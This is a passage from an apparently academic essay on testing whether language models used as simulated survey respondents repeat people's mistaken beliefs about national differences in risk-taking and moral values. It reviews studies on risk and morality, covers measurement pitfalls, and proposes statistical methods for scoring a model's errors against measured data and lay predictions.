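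The self-rating counts for slightly more than half of the index, so the index can rank two countries in the opposite order from the gambles. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese respondents score 0.10 standard deviations above Americans on the staircase gambles and 0.15 below them on the self-rating. The difference on the index is 0.473 × 0.10 − 0.527 × 0.15, or about −0.03, so the Americans come out as slightly more willing to take risks even though the Chinese respondents took more risk in the gambles.

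Although 78% of country pairs differ significantly in risk-taking on the index, Falk and colleagues found that only 9% of the variation lies between countries. The other 91% lies between people in the same country. Some of that 91% is noise, because people don't always give the same answers twice. When researchers repeat risk questions like these, the answers correlate at about 0.6, so perhaps 40% of the total variation is measurement error. Without that error, the countries' share would rise to 0.09 / 0.6, or 15%, which is still small.

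Suppose two countries' averages are 0.3 standard deviations apart, about as far as a typical country is from the world average. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the country with the higher average outscores a random person from the other in only about 59 of 100 pairs. A silicon sample could reproduce this national gap exactly and still misrepresent most of the variation among individuals.

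### Do the survey questions predict behaviour outside Germany?

The original test of the questions used only German students. Kosfeld, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) repeated it with 1,932 students in China, Colombia, Iran, Kenya and the United States in *Measuring Economic Preferences with Behavioral Experiments and Surveys Across the Globe*. To measure risk preferences, they gave each student two lists of 21 choices between a sure payment and a 50% chance of 1,000 points, and later exchanged the points for money. The students answered the survey questions on risk in a session a week apart, to keep one set of answers from influencing the other.

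Many of the questions predicted paid choices in all five countries, though sometimes only modestly. Imaginary versions of the paid experiments were the best predictors in every country. Self-ratings also correlated with behaviour, but they added little to the predictions from imaginary choices, and the most useful self-rating differed between countries.

Kosfeld and colleagues also looked for common components behind the answers and found that hypothetical and paid choices fell into one group and self-ratings into another. The two halves of the risk index therefore seem to measure related but different things, so the problem in the invented example above is a realistic one.

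It isn't obvious whether paid choices or survey answers are the better measure. In the same data, paid choices were more closely related to differences between countries, such as their level of development, while survey answers were better at predicting differences between individuals, such as who smokes or invests. Schneider and Sutter (2026) suggest in *Risk Preferences and Field Behavior* that survey answers often relate to behaviour in daily life because they capture "higher-order" risk preferences. One of these is prudence, a dislike of gambles whose worst outcomes are especially bad. Two people who are equally cautious about a coin flip can differ in prudence.

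### Paid gambles in thirty countries

*All over the map* (L'Haridon and Vieider, 2019) compared how 2,939 students in 30 countries chose between sure sums of money and 28 different gambles. The researchers paid each student for one randomly selected choice. A student who always chose the option with the higher average payoff could expect about 18 euros, adjusted for local prices.

A single number can't describe these choices, because people treat long shots and near-certainties differently. L'Haridon and Vieider therefore estimated how much weight $w$ people give to a probability $p$:

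$$w(p) = \exp\left(-\beta\,(-\ln p)^{\alpha}\right)$$

In this model, a gamble that pays 20 euros with probability $p$ and otherwise nothing is worth $20 \times w(p)$ euros to the person. The parameter $\alpha$ describes how sensitive people are to changes in probability, and $\beta$ describes their pessimism about winning. A higher $\beta$ makes every gamble for a gain less attractive. The worldwide estimates are $\alpha = 0.602$ and $\beta = 0.908$, which imply the following values:

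| Chance of winning 20 euros | Average payoff | Worth to the student |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 8 | €2.50 | €4.90 |
| 1 in 2 | €10.00 | €9.70 |
| 7 in 8 | €17.50 | €15.30 |

The same student is risk-seeking about the long shot, almost neutral about the coin flip and risk-averse about the near-certain win. In every country, students became less tolerant of risk as the chance of winning rose. Hsee and Weber's questionnaire used only coin flips, so their finding applies to the middle of this range.

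The Chinese participants were 204 students at Jiao Tong University in Shanghai, where Hsee and Weber had run their second study. They were slightly less pessimistic about gains than the American students, and so slightly more willing to gamble. For losses, the two countries showed the same general pattern. The gap between China and the United States is small compared with some others. Students in the United States, Germany and Australia were the most pessimistic, while those in Ethiopia, Nicaragua and Vietnam were far less pessimistic than either the Americans or the Chinese.

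Students in poorer countries generally took more risks. L'Haridon and Vieider call this surprising, because researchers had mostly assumed the opposite. Within a country, richer people tend to take more risks, and researchers expected the same of richer countries. So specialists, too, have mispredicted national differences in risk-taking.

Students in poor countries may come from unusually rich families, which could make their choices unrepresentative. But rural Ethiopians who did the same kind of task chose similarly to the Ethiopian students and took more risks than the Western students.

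These results also bear on the cushion hypothesis, Hsee and Weber's idea that family support makes gambling safer in collectivist societies. L'Haridon and Vieider point out that the differences between Weber and Hsee's four countries fit national income as well as collectivism. In their own data, a standard set of cultural scores, including one for individualism, explained almost nothing. If income is the real cause, the gap between China and the United States may have narrowed since these experiments were run in 2011 and 2012.

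Representative surveys give partly similar results. *The Global Variation in Risk and Time Preferences* (Becker, Borner and colleagues, 2026) compares the available datasets and finds broadly similar patterns, with some systematic differences between measurement methods. According to 190researchblog's summary of the work, *The Cultural Geography of Choice*, representative samples rank countries in a stable order, and people in more developed countries are often less willing to take risks. An earlier analysis of the Global Preference Survey had found only a weak relationship with national income. L'Haridon and Vieider suspect that the self-rating was responsible, because a question about "willingness to take risks" captures more than attitudes to gambles.

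### Gambles people read about and gambles they learn

All of these studies describe the gamble to the participant. In daily life, people often have to learn the odds from experience, and this may change the differences between countries. *Comparing experience- and description-based economic preferences across 11 countries* (Anllo, Bavard and colleagues, 2024) tested both situations with 561 participants, including 49 in China and 50 in the United States.

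In the learning task, participants repeatedly chose between two abstract symbols and saw how many points each one gave. Symbol A gave 10 points 25% of the time and always appeared beside a better symbol that gave 10 points 75% of the time. Symbol B gave 1 point 75% of the time and always appeared beside a worse symbol that gave 1 point 25% of the time. When the researchers later paired A with B, participants chose A only 33% of the time, even though it averaged 2.5 points and B averaged 0.75. They seem to have remembered how each symbol compared with the one it had originally appeared beside instead of how many points it gave.

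When the researchers stated the odds and payoffs of the same two gambles, participants chose the better one 60% of the time.

Choices between described gambles differed significantly from country to country, but when people learned the gambles by trial, their choices showed no reliable national differences, and people in all eleven countries made the same mistake. This suggests that a national gap in answers to described gambles may not carry over to decisions people make from experience. It doesn't show that risk aversion is the same everywhere when people learn by trial, because the task mainly revealed a shared way of learning, and about 50 people per country is too few to rule out small differences.

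The study is less useful for comparing China with the United States. Across eleven countries, Anllo and colleagues estimated that people in Chile were the most averse to risk in the described gambles and people in Israel the least. They chose the sample size to detect the learning mistake within each country, and it is too small to rank two countries with similar estimates.

### Are Chinese people more risk-seeking than Americans?

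Chinese students were more risk-seeking than American students when choosing between a described gamble and a sure sum. The gap was clear in Hsee and Weber's imaginary gambles and slight in l'Haridon and Vieider's paid ones. This supports calling the students' predictions a mistake, because Hsee and Weber had asked them to predict this same kind of choice by the same kind of person.

The evidence doesn't justify the broader claim that Chinese people take more risks than Americans. The Global Preference Survey covers whole populations, but any difference between the Chinese and American scores on its risk index could come entirely from the self-ratings. Falk and colleagues report that the ten most risk-tolerant countries in the survey are all in the Middle East or Africa, so neither China nor the United States is an extreme case.

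The result can also depend on who is in the sample. In the survey, Falk and colleagues estimate that American women score 0.38 standard deviations below American men on risk-taking, while Chinese women score 0.21 below Chinese men. Americans' average score relative to Chinese people's is therefore about 0.17 standard deviations higher in a sample of men than in a sample of women, which is enough to reverse a small difference between the countries.

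If Americans did score higher on another measure of risk-taking, Hsee and Weber's students would still have been wrong about the coin flips, but their mistake would be narrower. Someone who says that Americans are bolder may mean that more Americans describe themselves as risk-takers or start companies, and could be right about that.

The same caution applies to language models. If a simulated American gives a higher self-rating than a simulated Chinese person, a researcher should compare the answers with real self-ratings before blaming a stereotype. Comparing them with coin flips instead could make an accurate answer look like a reversal.

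### Moral dilemmas and moral ratings

The best-known data on moral choices come from the Moral Machine, a website that Awad and colleagues (2018) built for *The Moral Machine Experiment*. Visitors see a self-driving car with failed brakes and decide who should die, for example two elderly pedestrians or a child in the car. The researchers collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. They varied nine features of the dilemmas, including the number of people on each side, their age, their social status and whether they were crossing legally.

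To measure the effect of age, the researchers compare how often visitors spare the young and the old, averaged over all the other features:

$$\Delta_{\text{age}} = P(\text{spared} \mid \text{young}) - P(\text{spared} \mid \text{old})$$

Suppose visitors in one country spare the young in 75% of these dilemmas and the old in 25%, while visitors in another spare them in 60% and 40%. Both groups favor the young, but the effect is 50 percentage points in the first country and 20 in the second. Awad and colleagues found that the preference for sparing the young was weaker in a group of mostly Asian and Middle Eastern countries than in Western ones. A foreigner could know about this gap and still wrongly predict that people in the mostly Asian and Middle Eastern group would rather save the old.

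The moral foundations questionnaire measures values instead of decisions. Atari and colleagues (2023) revised it in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, partly because the original treated fairness as one value, although people disagree about whether equal shares or earned shares are fair. The revised version has 36 statements, six for each of the six values that Zewail and colleagues asked models to estimate. People rate how well each statement describes them, and their score for a value is the average of their ratings for its six statements. A country's score is the average of its participants' scores.

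Researchers can check survey answers about risk against paid gambles, but they have no comparable standard for the moral data. Nobody can test what people would do with a car that has to kill someone, and Hugh-Jones found that people's stated views on questionable acts had almost no relation to whether they cheated in his quiz. The questionnaire is still a valid benchmark for predicting how people will answer it, which is the task researchers usually give a model.

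### What can distort a comparison between countries

The Moral Machine's visitors chose to take part, and most were young, male and college-educated. Forty million decisions make the random error tiny but don't reduce this bias. The bias can also differ between countries, since visitors from a country where few people use foreign websites are probably less typical of their compatriots than American visitors are of theirs.

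Student samples raise a similar concern, but Kosfeld and colleagues offer some reassurance about risk. They report that preferences varied about as much among students in their five countries and Germany as in representative samples from the same countries.

The preferences a study finds also depend on the answers it offers. The Moral Machine has no option for treating everyone equally. When Bigman and Gray (2020) added one in *Life and Death Decisions of Autonomous Vehicles*, most people preferred it to favoring the young or the rich. A forced choice may therefore show which group people lean toward saving without showing that they want a car to favor that group.

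Translation can change the question. For the Global Preference Survey, translators put each question into the local language, and another translator put it back to check for differences. Gallup also tried the questions on 10 to 15 people in each of 22 countries. Some Muslim participants were uncomfortable with the word "lottery", so Falk and colleagues replaced it with "draw". Some errors remained after these checks. In one of the languages used in Uganda, the draw paid ten times as much as it should have while the sure payments stayed the same, which made gambling look far more attractive to 132 people. The Farsi version multiplied all the sums by ten for every respondent in Iran.

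Rating scales add another problem, because people use them differently. Some tend to agree with any statement, and others avoid the ends of the scale. *Response Style and Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Rating Scales Among East Asian and North American Students* (Chen, Lee and Stevenson, 1995) found that Japanese and Chinese students were more likely than North Americans to choose the midpoint. So two countries can hold a value equally strongly and still have different average ratings.

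If people in one country add half a point to every moral rating, they will seem to care more about all six values. Researchers can correct for this by comparing each person's rating for Care, say, with that person's average over all six values. But the correction also removes any real difference in how strongly people hold moral values overall.

People may also rate themselves against their compatriots. A fairly cautious person in a very cautious country may feel like a risk-taker and answer 8 out of 10. Heine and colleagues (2002) call this the reference-group effect in *What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?* Let $\bar{\theta}$ be a country's true average, and suppose people subtract a fraction $k$ of what they believe their compatriots' average to be. If their belief is correct, the average self-rating is

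$$\bar{r} = \bar{\theta} - k\,\bar{\theta} = (1-k)\,\bar{\theta}.$$

At $k = 0.5$ the measured gap between two countries is half the true one, and at $k = 1$ it disappears.

But people are often wrong about their compatriots. The formula then becomes $\bar{r} = \bar{\theta} - k\bar{P}$, where $\bar{P}$ is the average they predict, so a mistaken lay prediction can become part of the measured preference. Hsee and Weber's American students scored 3.41 for their own choices but predicted 4.19 for other Americans, while the Chinese students scored 4.23 and predicted 4.28 for other Chinese. If they had rated themselves purely by comparison with their compatriots ($k = 1$), the Americans would have averaged −0.78 and the Chinese −0.05. Both averages would have been zero if both groups had judged their compatriots correctly, so the gap of 0.73 points would come entirely from mistaken beliefs, mainly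 the Americans' overestimate of how bold other Americans were.

The staircase largely avoids these last two problems. A choice between 160 euros and a draw involves no rating scale, and people can make it without thinking about what anyone else would do.

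## How to test whether a model repeats a human error

Suppose a model answers Hsee and Weber's questionnaire in the role of American and Chinese students, and the simulated Americans score 0.20 points higher than the simulated Chinese. The real students differed in the opposite direction, so the model is wrong about who gambles more. To find out whether it makes the same error as people in Chicago and Shanghai, a researcher also needs the gap those people predicted.

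### Scoring one national gap

Let $T$ be the national gap as measured, $H$ the gap that people predict and $M$ the gap between simulated respondents. ($M$ now stands for the model, not for a measured share.) The share of the human error that the model reproduces is

$$s = \frac{M - T}{H - T}.$$

A model that matches the measurement scores 0, and a model that matches the lay prediction scores 1.

Hsee and Weber's American students scored 3.41 and their Chinese students 4.23, so $T$ is −0.82. The average predictions were 4.60 for Americans and 3.97 for Chinese people, so $H$ is +0.63. For the model with a gap of +0.20,

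$$s = \frac{0.20 + 0.82}{0.63 + 0.82} = \frac{1.02}{1.45} \approx 0.70.$$

No study seems to have collected all three gaps for risk choices in different countries, so the model's +0.20 and the model gaps in this table are invented.

| Invented model gap | $s$ | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 0.01 | Almost exactly the measured gap |
| 0 | 0.57 | No difference between the countries |
| +0.6 | 0.98 | Almost exactly the lay prediction |
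| +2 | 1.94 | The popular mistake, but about three times as large |

The gap of zero is the easiest to misread. A model that ignores nationality altogether gets a score of 0.57, which could be mistaken for a sign that it reproduces a bit more than half of the stereotype, so researchers should always report $M$ next to $s$. With a gap of +2, the popular mistake could explain the direction of the error but not its size.

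Whose predictions the researcher uses matters little here. American students predicted a gap of +0.54, which would change the +0.20 model's score to 0.75, and Chinese students predicted +0.75, which would change it to 0.65. If the two groups had disagreed about which country gambles more, the researcher would have to decide in advance whose mistake to test for.

The score is useless when people are nearly right. If $T$ is 0.30, $H$ is 0.35 and $M$ is 0.20, the model is only 0.10 away from the truth, but $s$ is −2. A few scores like that would dominate the average in a study with many questions, so such a study needs another method.

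### From one gap to many

Call each question about a pair of countries an item, and number the items $i$. A regression can then estimate how closely the model's gaps follow the measured and the predicted ones:

$$M_i = a + b_T T_i + b_H H_i + e_i$$

If the model's gaps are a blend of the measured gaps and lay predictions, $(1-s)T + sH$, then $b_T$ is $1-s$ and $b_H$ is $s$. So $b_T$ is near 1 and $b_H$ is near 0 when the model's gaps follow the measurements, and the reverse is true when they follow lay predictions. If both coefficients are near 0, the model's gaps have little relation to either. The constant $a$ captures a shift that is the same in every question, such as Americans always gambling a little more in the model's answers, and $e_i$ is the remainder.

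This test only works if people's predictions vary from item to item. In Hsee and Weber's four sets of questions, the predicted gaps all lay between +0.54 and +0.75, while the measured gaps were −1.06 for large wins, −1.17 for small wins, −0.84 for large fines and −0.21 for small fines. A model that adds 0.6 to every American score would be almost impossible to distinguish from one that follows the predictions, and the regression might put the whole stereotype into $a$. The test needs some items where people expect the other country to score higher, and some where their predictions are right.

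Adding countries helps, but less than it seems to. The 1,128 possible pairs among 48 countries all come from the same 48 averages, so a researcher who treats the pairs as independent will be far too confident.

Few surveys record both people's own answers and their predictions of others' answers across many countries. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* uses one that does, the Global Climate Change Survey, with 129,902 respondents in 125 countries. The paper also compares the language models with ordinary regressions on data the regressions had not seen, a good way to check whether a language model adds anything. But respondents predicted the answers of their compatriots, so the survey can't be used to test whether a model shares people's mistakes about foreigners.

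### How noise imitates a stereotype

The measured gap comes from a sample, so chance can make a shared error appear where there is none. If the students in the Chicago sample happen to be unusually cautious, the model and the public will both seem to overestimate how much Americans gamble, because the researcher compares both with the same unrepresentative figure.

Write the observed gap as $\hat{T} = T + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is sampling noise. The researcher can only calculate the errors $M - \hat{T}$ and $H - \hat{T}$, and both contain $-\varepsilon$. If the noise is unrelated to everything else,

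$$\text{Cov}(M - \hat{T},\, H - \hat{T}) = \text{Cov}(M - T,\, H - T) + \text{Var}(\varepsilon).$$

The last term is never negative, so correlating the two errors directly makes them look more alike than they are. Suppose the model's errors and people's errors are unrelated, and each has a standard deviation of 0.3 across items. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 1, samples of 50 people per country produce noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 in each gap. The measured errors will then correlate at 0.04 / (0.09 + 0.04), or about 0.31, instead of 0.

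The regression doesn't subtract $\hat{T}$ from both sides, but noise can distort its results too. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates this with ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools, which both rise on hot days. The link between them disappears once an analyst controls for the recorded temperature. Westfall and Yarkoni then ran 10,000 simulations of 120 days each, in which the analyst has only people's ratings of how hot it felt, and 60% of the variation in the ratings is noise (a reliability of 0.4). In 92% of the simulations, ice cream sales still seemed to predict deaths after controlling for the ratings.

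In the regression for national gaps, the measured gap plays the part of the temperature and the lay prediction that of the ice cream. Take a model that reproduces the true gaps perfectly and contains no stereotype at all. Let $\alpha$ be the reliability of the measured gaps and $\rho$ the correlation between lay predictions and the true gaps. With the true gaps and the predictions scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the regression will on average give

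$$b_H = \frac{\rho\,(1 - \alpha)}{1 - \alpha\rho^2}.$$

If $\rho$ is 0.6 and $\alpha$ is 0.8, this perfect model has a $b_H$ of 0.17. If $\alpha$ drops to 0.6, $b_H$ rises to 0.31. The false effect is zero if people's predictions are unrelated to the truth, and negative if people tend to get the gaps backwards. So noise in the regression creates a false stereotype only when people are partly right across the items, as they often will be if the items include familiar facts. If most items are reversals, noise can hide a real stereotype instead.

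Adding items makes the problem worse, because more data let the analyst detect the false effect with more confidence. In Westfall and Yarkoni's calculations, measures with a reliability of 0.8 give a false positive 9% of the time with 300 observations and 25% of the time with 30,000, even though the correlations in the larger example are only half as strong. Adding respondents in each country helps, because it reduces the noise in each gap. If 9% of the variation in risk-taking lies between countries, as in the Global Preference Survey, samples of 50 people per country give gaps with a reliability of about 0.83, and samples of 1,000 give about 0.99.

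Another remedy is to calculate the two errors from different people. The researcher randomly splits the respondents into halves $a$ and $b$, works out $T$ and $H$ in each half, and estimates

$$\hat{s} = \frac{\sum_i (M_i - T_{ia})(H_{ib} - T_{ib})}{\sum_i (H_{ia} - T_{ia})(H_{ib} - T_{ib})}.$$

Sampling error in half $a$ no longer affects the factor from half $b$, so the noise averages out over many items instead of building up. This works even when the same people supply both the choices and the predictions, as Hsee and Weber's students did. But each half is smaller, so its estimates are less precise.

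Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv (2015), in *Experimenting with Measurement Error*, use a similar idea for individuals. They estimate that noise makes up 30–40% of the variation in common measures of risk attitudes. They suggest measuring everything at least twice and keeping only what the measures have in common, or controlling for several measures instead of one. An earlier experiment had found that men are keener to compete than women, even after controlling for risk attitudes and overconfidence. When Gillen and colleagues repeated it with Caltech students and used several measures of risk attitudes and overconfidence, the remaining difference was no longer significant. Noisy controls could also make a lay prediction look like a separate influence on a model.

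None of these methods removes an error that affects everyone in a country. If Chinese respondents prefer the middle of a rating scale, $T$ will be wrong by the same amount in both halves of the sample.

### Other explanations for the same score

We can't conclude from a high $s$ that a model has absorbed a stereotype, or from a low one that it knows how people choose. The scores for each country are more informative than the gap alone. This table compares Hsee and Weber's figures with those of four hypothetical models.

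| | American score | Chinese score | Gap | $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 3.41 | 4.23 | −0.82 | 0 |
| Lay prediction | 4.60 | 3.97 | +0.63 | 1 |
| Model that always answers as an American | 3.41 | 3.41 | 0 | 0.57 |
| Model that maximises the average payoff | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 | 0.57 |
| Model that always takes the sure sum | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.57 |
| Model that has memorised the study | 3.41 | 4.23 | −0.82 | 0 |

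If a model answers as an American no matter which persona it is given, it will be accurate about Americans and wrong about everyone else. A researcher can detect this by comparing the model's answers for two other countries, such as China and Poland. There will be no gap between the two simulated groups, and both will match the American data.

The payoff maximiser is easier to mistake for a model that repeats the human error. People overestimated the American score by 1.19 points, and this model overestimates it by 1.09. A study that simulated only Americans would conclude that the model had repeated the human mistake almost exactly, although it had only calculated which option pays more. This is a realistic worry, because Hullman and colleagues note that models frequently fit theories of rational choice better than people do in economic tasks. The Chinese score reveals the difference, because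 people guessed 0.26 points too low and the model is 0.27 too high. A maximiser also switches to the sure sum at the same point whatever the stakes, whereas the American students scored 2.49 for large wins and 3.91 for small ones.

If a model gives the same answer for every country, that answer may have nothing to do with risk. The model might always pick the option listed first, for instance. Changing the order of the options or the size of the guaranteed sum will usually reveal this.

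Memorisation, by contrast, makes a model look better than it is. Hsee and Weber's paper has been public since 1999, and a model may have been trained on it or one of its many summaries. Researchers can test for memorisation by using new stakes, other countries or data that were unpublished when the model was trained. They can also use Hsee and Weber's second study, which found a difference between Chinese and American students for investments but not for essays or medicine. A model that has learned only the main finding might predict that Chinese students will take more risks in all three.

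### Measuring spread as well as averages

Suppose 60% of students in Shanghai take a gamble, and nothing in their profiles indicates which ones. A model that makes every simulated student gamble is right about 60% of individuals, but it puts the group's gambling rate at 100%. If the model instead makes each student gamble with a probability of 60%, it matches the group's rate on average but is right about only 52% of individuals (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

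Wang, Wang and colleagues found this conflict in practice in *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (2026). They tested eleven models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, on party preference, immigration, religion and reactions to a corporate scandal. Giving a model more information about each person generally made it better at predicting individuals, but sometimes moved the simulated population further from the real one. They measured this distance as the share of simulated people who would have to change their answers to match the real distribution. It would be 40% for the model that makes every student gamble. Simulating more people made the results steadier, up to about 50 to 100 people, but didn't remove the models' systematic errors. The study compared the simulations only with people's measured answers, so it doesn't show whether people predicting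 those answers would make the same errors.

Another measure of spread is entropy, $-\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$, where $p_k$ is the share of people who give answer $k$. It is 0 if everyone agrees, 0.97 for a 60–40 split and 1 for an even split between two answers.

The most detailed test of how models link answers to groups comes from Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B the traits of real respondents to two surveys. One was the General Social Survey of Americans, from which they took ten questions. The other was the World Values Survey, from which they took 16 questions and respondents in 63 countries. They then calculated how much of the variation in answers lies between groups:

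$$\eta^2 = \frac{\text{variation between groups}}{\text{variation between groups} + \text{variation within groups}}$$

If $\eta^2$ is 0, knowing someone's group says nothing about their answer, and if it is 1, the group determines the answer completely. The stereotyping index is the difference between the simulated and the real value:

$$\Delta\eta^2 = \eta^2_{\text{model}} - \eta^2_{\text{human}}$$

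The index was positive for nearly every combination of question and group. In the most extreme cases, political views explained about 10% of the variation in real Americans' attitudes to gender roles but 60–69% in the simulated answers, and about 1.5% of the variation in real people's confidence in banks but up to 67% in the simulated answers. When the models gave single answers, each model's median index was between 0.03 and 0.08 in the American survey and between 0.03 and 0.14 in the World Values Survey. The larger model in each family had the higher median in both surveys.

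Chen and colleagues also measured the gap between the groups most and least likely to answer at the high end of the scale. Sonnet's typical gap was 2.3 times the real one in the American survey and 2.5 times in the World Values Survey. On the question of whether the government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people, education groups differed by less than 5 points in reality and by 74 points in the simulation. The models were also poor at predicting individuals' values. In the World Values Survey they gave the right answer 17–28% of the time, while choosing the most common answer among people of the same country, education and age was right about 39% of the time.

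Chen and colleagues conclude that models exaggerate the differences between demographic groups rather than blurring ("flattening") them. But their index also rises when a model understates the variation within groups, even if it gets the differences between groups exactly right. Suppose two equally large countries have averages 0.3 apart, and answers within each have a standard deviation of 1. Then $\eta^2$ is about 0.02. If a model reproduces both averages but shrinks the standard deviation to 0.3, its $\eta^2$ is 0.20.

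The comparison of gaps has the same ambiguity, because it depends on how many people in each group are above a cut-off. If answers follow a bell curve and the cut-off is halfway between the two averages, 56% of people in one country and 44% in the other are above it. With the smaller spread, the shares become 69% and 31%, so the gap more than triples even though the averages stay the same.

Small samples may have inflated the index further. Chen and colleagues calculated the human $\eta^2$ from the full surveys but the simulated one from about 100 people per question, each simulated twice. In a sample of $n$ people split into $k$ groups with no real difference between them, chance alone gives an expected $\eta^2$ of $(k-1)/(n-1)$, or about 0.06 for seven political groups and 100 people. That is about as large as the median index for the American survey, and Chen and colleagues describe no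 correction for it. The problem could be larger for countries, since they divided only about 90 simulated people per question among them.

These objections weaken the medians much more than the extreme cases. With only three possible answers, neither chance nor a smaller spread within groups can turn 1.5% into 67%. The spread could shrink that much only if nearly everyone in a group gave the same answer, and groups that gave different answers would then be at least a whole step apart. So the models exaggerate some differences, though how often is less certain. Future studies could resolve this by reporting the differences between group averages separately from the standard deviations within groups.

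*Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (2026) found a related pattern in simulated beliefs about misinformation. People's traits explained far more of the variation in the simulated answers than in the real ones. Neither study asked people to predict the groups' answers, so neither shows whether the public exaggerates the same differences by the same amount.

### Choices that change the result

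Whether a stereotype appears can depend on the wording of the prompt. In *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026) collected people's own answers, people's predictions and models' answers in one study. This test requires the same design, but their study covered groups within a country instead of nations. Participants described what they saw in abstract art and inkblots, or predicted what a group such as Republicans would see. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.2 11B also did both tasks.

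Zhao and colleagues then had a model guess from the words alone whether a description belonged to a Republican or a Democrat, where 50% would be chance. The guesses were right 50.5% of the time when GPT-4o mini answered in the role of a partisan, and 90.4% of the time when it predicted what partisans would see. The corresponding figures for people were 49.3% and 65.0%. GPT-4o mini also did the guessing, and it may detect its own stereotypes more easily than people's, but the pattern was similar with Llama as the judge (54.0% and 83.8% for GPT-4o mini, 46.0% and 57.4% for people). A researcher who used only the persona prompt would therefore have missed the extreme partisan stereotype that the prediction prompt revealed in this model.

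Many prompts mix simulation with prediction. Chen and colleagues told their models they were simulating a person, but then asked them to "predict how this specific person would answer" and to do so "based only on this profile". The last instruction may itself encourage a model to rely on demographic traits.

Hsee and Weber's students each read the questionnaire in their own language. If a researcher likewise prompts a simulated American in English and a simulated Chinese student in Chinese, a difference in their answers could come from the language instead of the persona. The researcher can separate the two effects by running both personas in both languages and comparing the personas within each language.

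The test also needs to control for the value of money. Hsee and Weber told the students making predictions to assume that one yuan was worth as much to someone in China as one dollar was to someone in the United States. Without that instruction, a simulated Chinese student who can win 2,000 yuan stands to gain much less than an American who can win $2,000. The real students gambled more when the prize was small, so a model could produce the measured gap from the exchange rate alone.

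The order and labels of the options can change a model's answers, though they shouldn't. Chen and colleagues found that reversing the order changed 10% of Sonnet's and 11% of Haiku's answers to the American survey, compared with 1% and 3% when they ran the same prompt twice. In a spot check on the World Values Survey, reversing the order changed 14% and 23% of answers. The older and smaller Llama 2 7B was far less stable. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, gave it 50,000 dilemmas from the Moral Machine. When they renamed "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", nearly all of its apparent moral preferences reversed, because it now chose "(B)" almost whenever it gave a valid answer.

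A model's preference for a label can easily look like a moral preference. If option B spares the young in 60% of the dilemmas and the old in 40%, a model that always chooses B will seem to favor the young by 20 percentage points. Oh and Demberg found this kind of imbalance in the dilemmas an earlier study used. They recommend a balanced set, in which each kind of person appears equally often under each label.

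Researchers also have to choose between collecting single answers and asking the model to state a distribution of answers. Stated distributions are usually closer to the real ones. Chen and colleagues scored the difference between the model's distribution and the real one from 0 (identical) to 1. On the World Values Survey, single answers scored between 0.23 and 0.38, and stated distributions scored between 0.04 and 0.05 for Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, the two models that reliably produced them. Haiku's usable distributions scored about as well, but 40% of its replies were unusable, as were 85% of those from the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B. But asking for a distribution means asking what other people would choose, so it may also be more likely to produce something like a lay prediction.

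Estimates of these distributions also differ between models. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) asked nine open-weight models how likely travellers were to choose each of 300 American airports, and asked similar questions about restaurants and products. The answers depended more on the choice of model than on the wording of the prompt, and even Llama models of different sizes rarely gave the same five most popular destinations. The study covered consumer choices and did not compare nations, but its results are a reason not to generalise from one model to all models.

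With so many options, a researcher can get very different results depending on which version of the test they choose. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, created 252 versions of one silicon sample by varying the model, its settings, the personal details in the prompt and the number of questions per prompt. Versions that did well on one criterion, such as ranking individuals, often did badly on another, such as matching the distribution of answers. Cummins also repeated one of Argyle and colleagues' analyses of American voters in 66 ways, and the correlation between the human and simulated patterns ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. Researchers studying national stereotypes should therefore fix their prompts and models before they look at $s$, or report the whole range of scores that reasonable choices produce.

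## Models compared with people's beliefs about other groups

Four studies come closer than most to testing whether models share people's errors, because they include evidence of what people believe about others. They deal with identity groups in the United States, people choosing between gambles, people looking at inkblots, and opinions on climate action in 125 countries. Only the climate study compares countries, and its participants judged people in their own country. So none of the four can show whether a model repeats people's mistaken beliefs about people in other countries.

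### Insiders, outsiders and personas

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, tested whether a model given a persona prompt writes like members of a group describing themselves or like outsiders imitating them. The study covers 16 identities within the United States, such as Black women, Baby Boomers and people with impaired vision. These identities are based on race, gender, age and disability, not nationality.

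For each identity, 100 members answered as themselves and 100 outsiders wrote about the group or in its voice, for a total of 3,200 participants. The outsiders for "man" were all women, for example, and 83 of the 100 outsiders for "Black woman" were White. Everyone answered in their own words. One question was what it is like to be a member of the group in American society today, and two others were about political topics where the groups' opinions differ, such as immigration or gun regulation. Some participants also judged whether messages were offensive, or reworded gloomy messages in a positive way.

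Wang and colleagues asked the same questions of GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and two small open models, Llama-2-Chat 7B and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored 7B. They told each model to answer from the perspective of a member of a particular group, such as "a non-binary person living in America". They ran the models in July and August 2023, so these models are now several generations old.

To compare the answers, the researchers first removed words that named the identity, so that a phrase like "as a woman" couldn't give an answer away. They then used a program called Sentence-BERT to turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Let $d$ be the distance between two embeddings, $m$ a model's answer, $I$ the insiders' answers and $O$ the outsiders' answers. The comparison is then

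$$\min_{i \in I} d(m, i) - \min_{o \in O} d(m, o).$$

A positive value means that an outsider gave the answer closest to the model's. Five other measures were based on the average distance to the whole group, shared words and word pairs, and ratings on a five-point scale, such as how hard an answer makes life in America sound.

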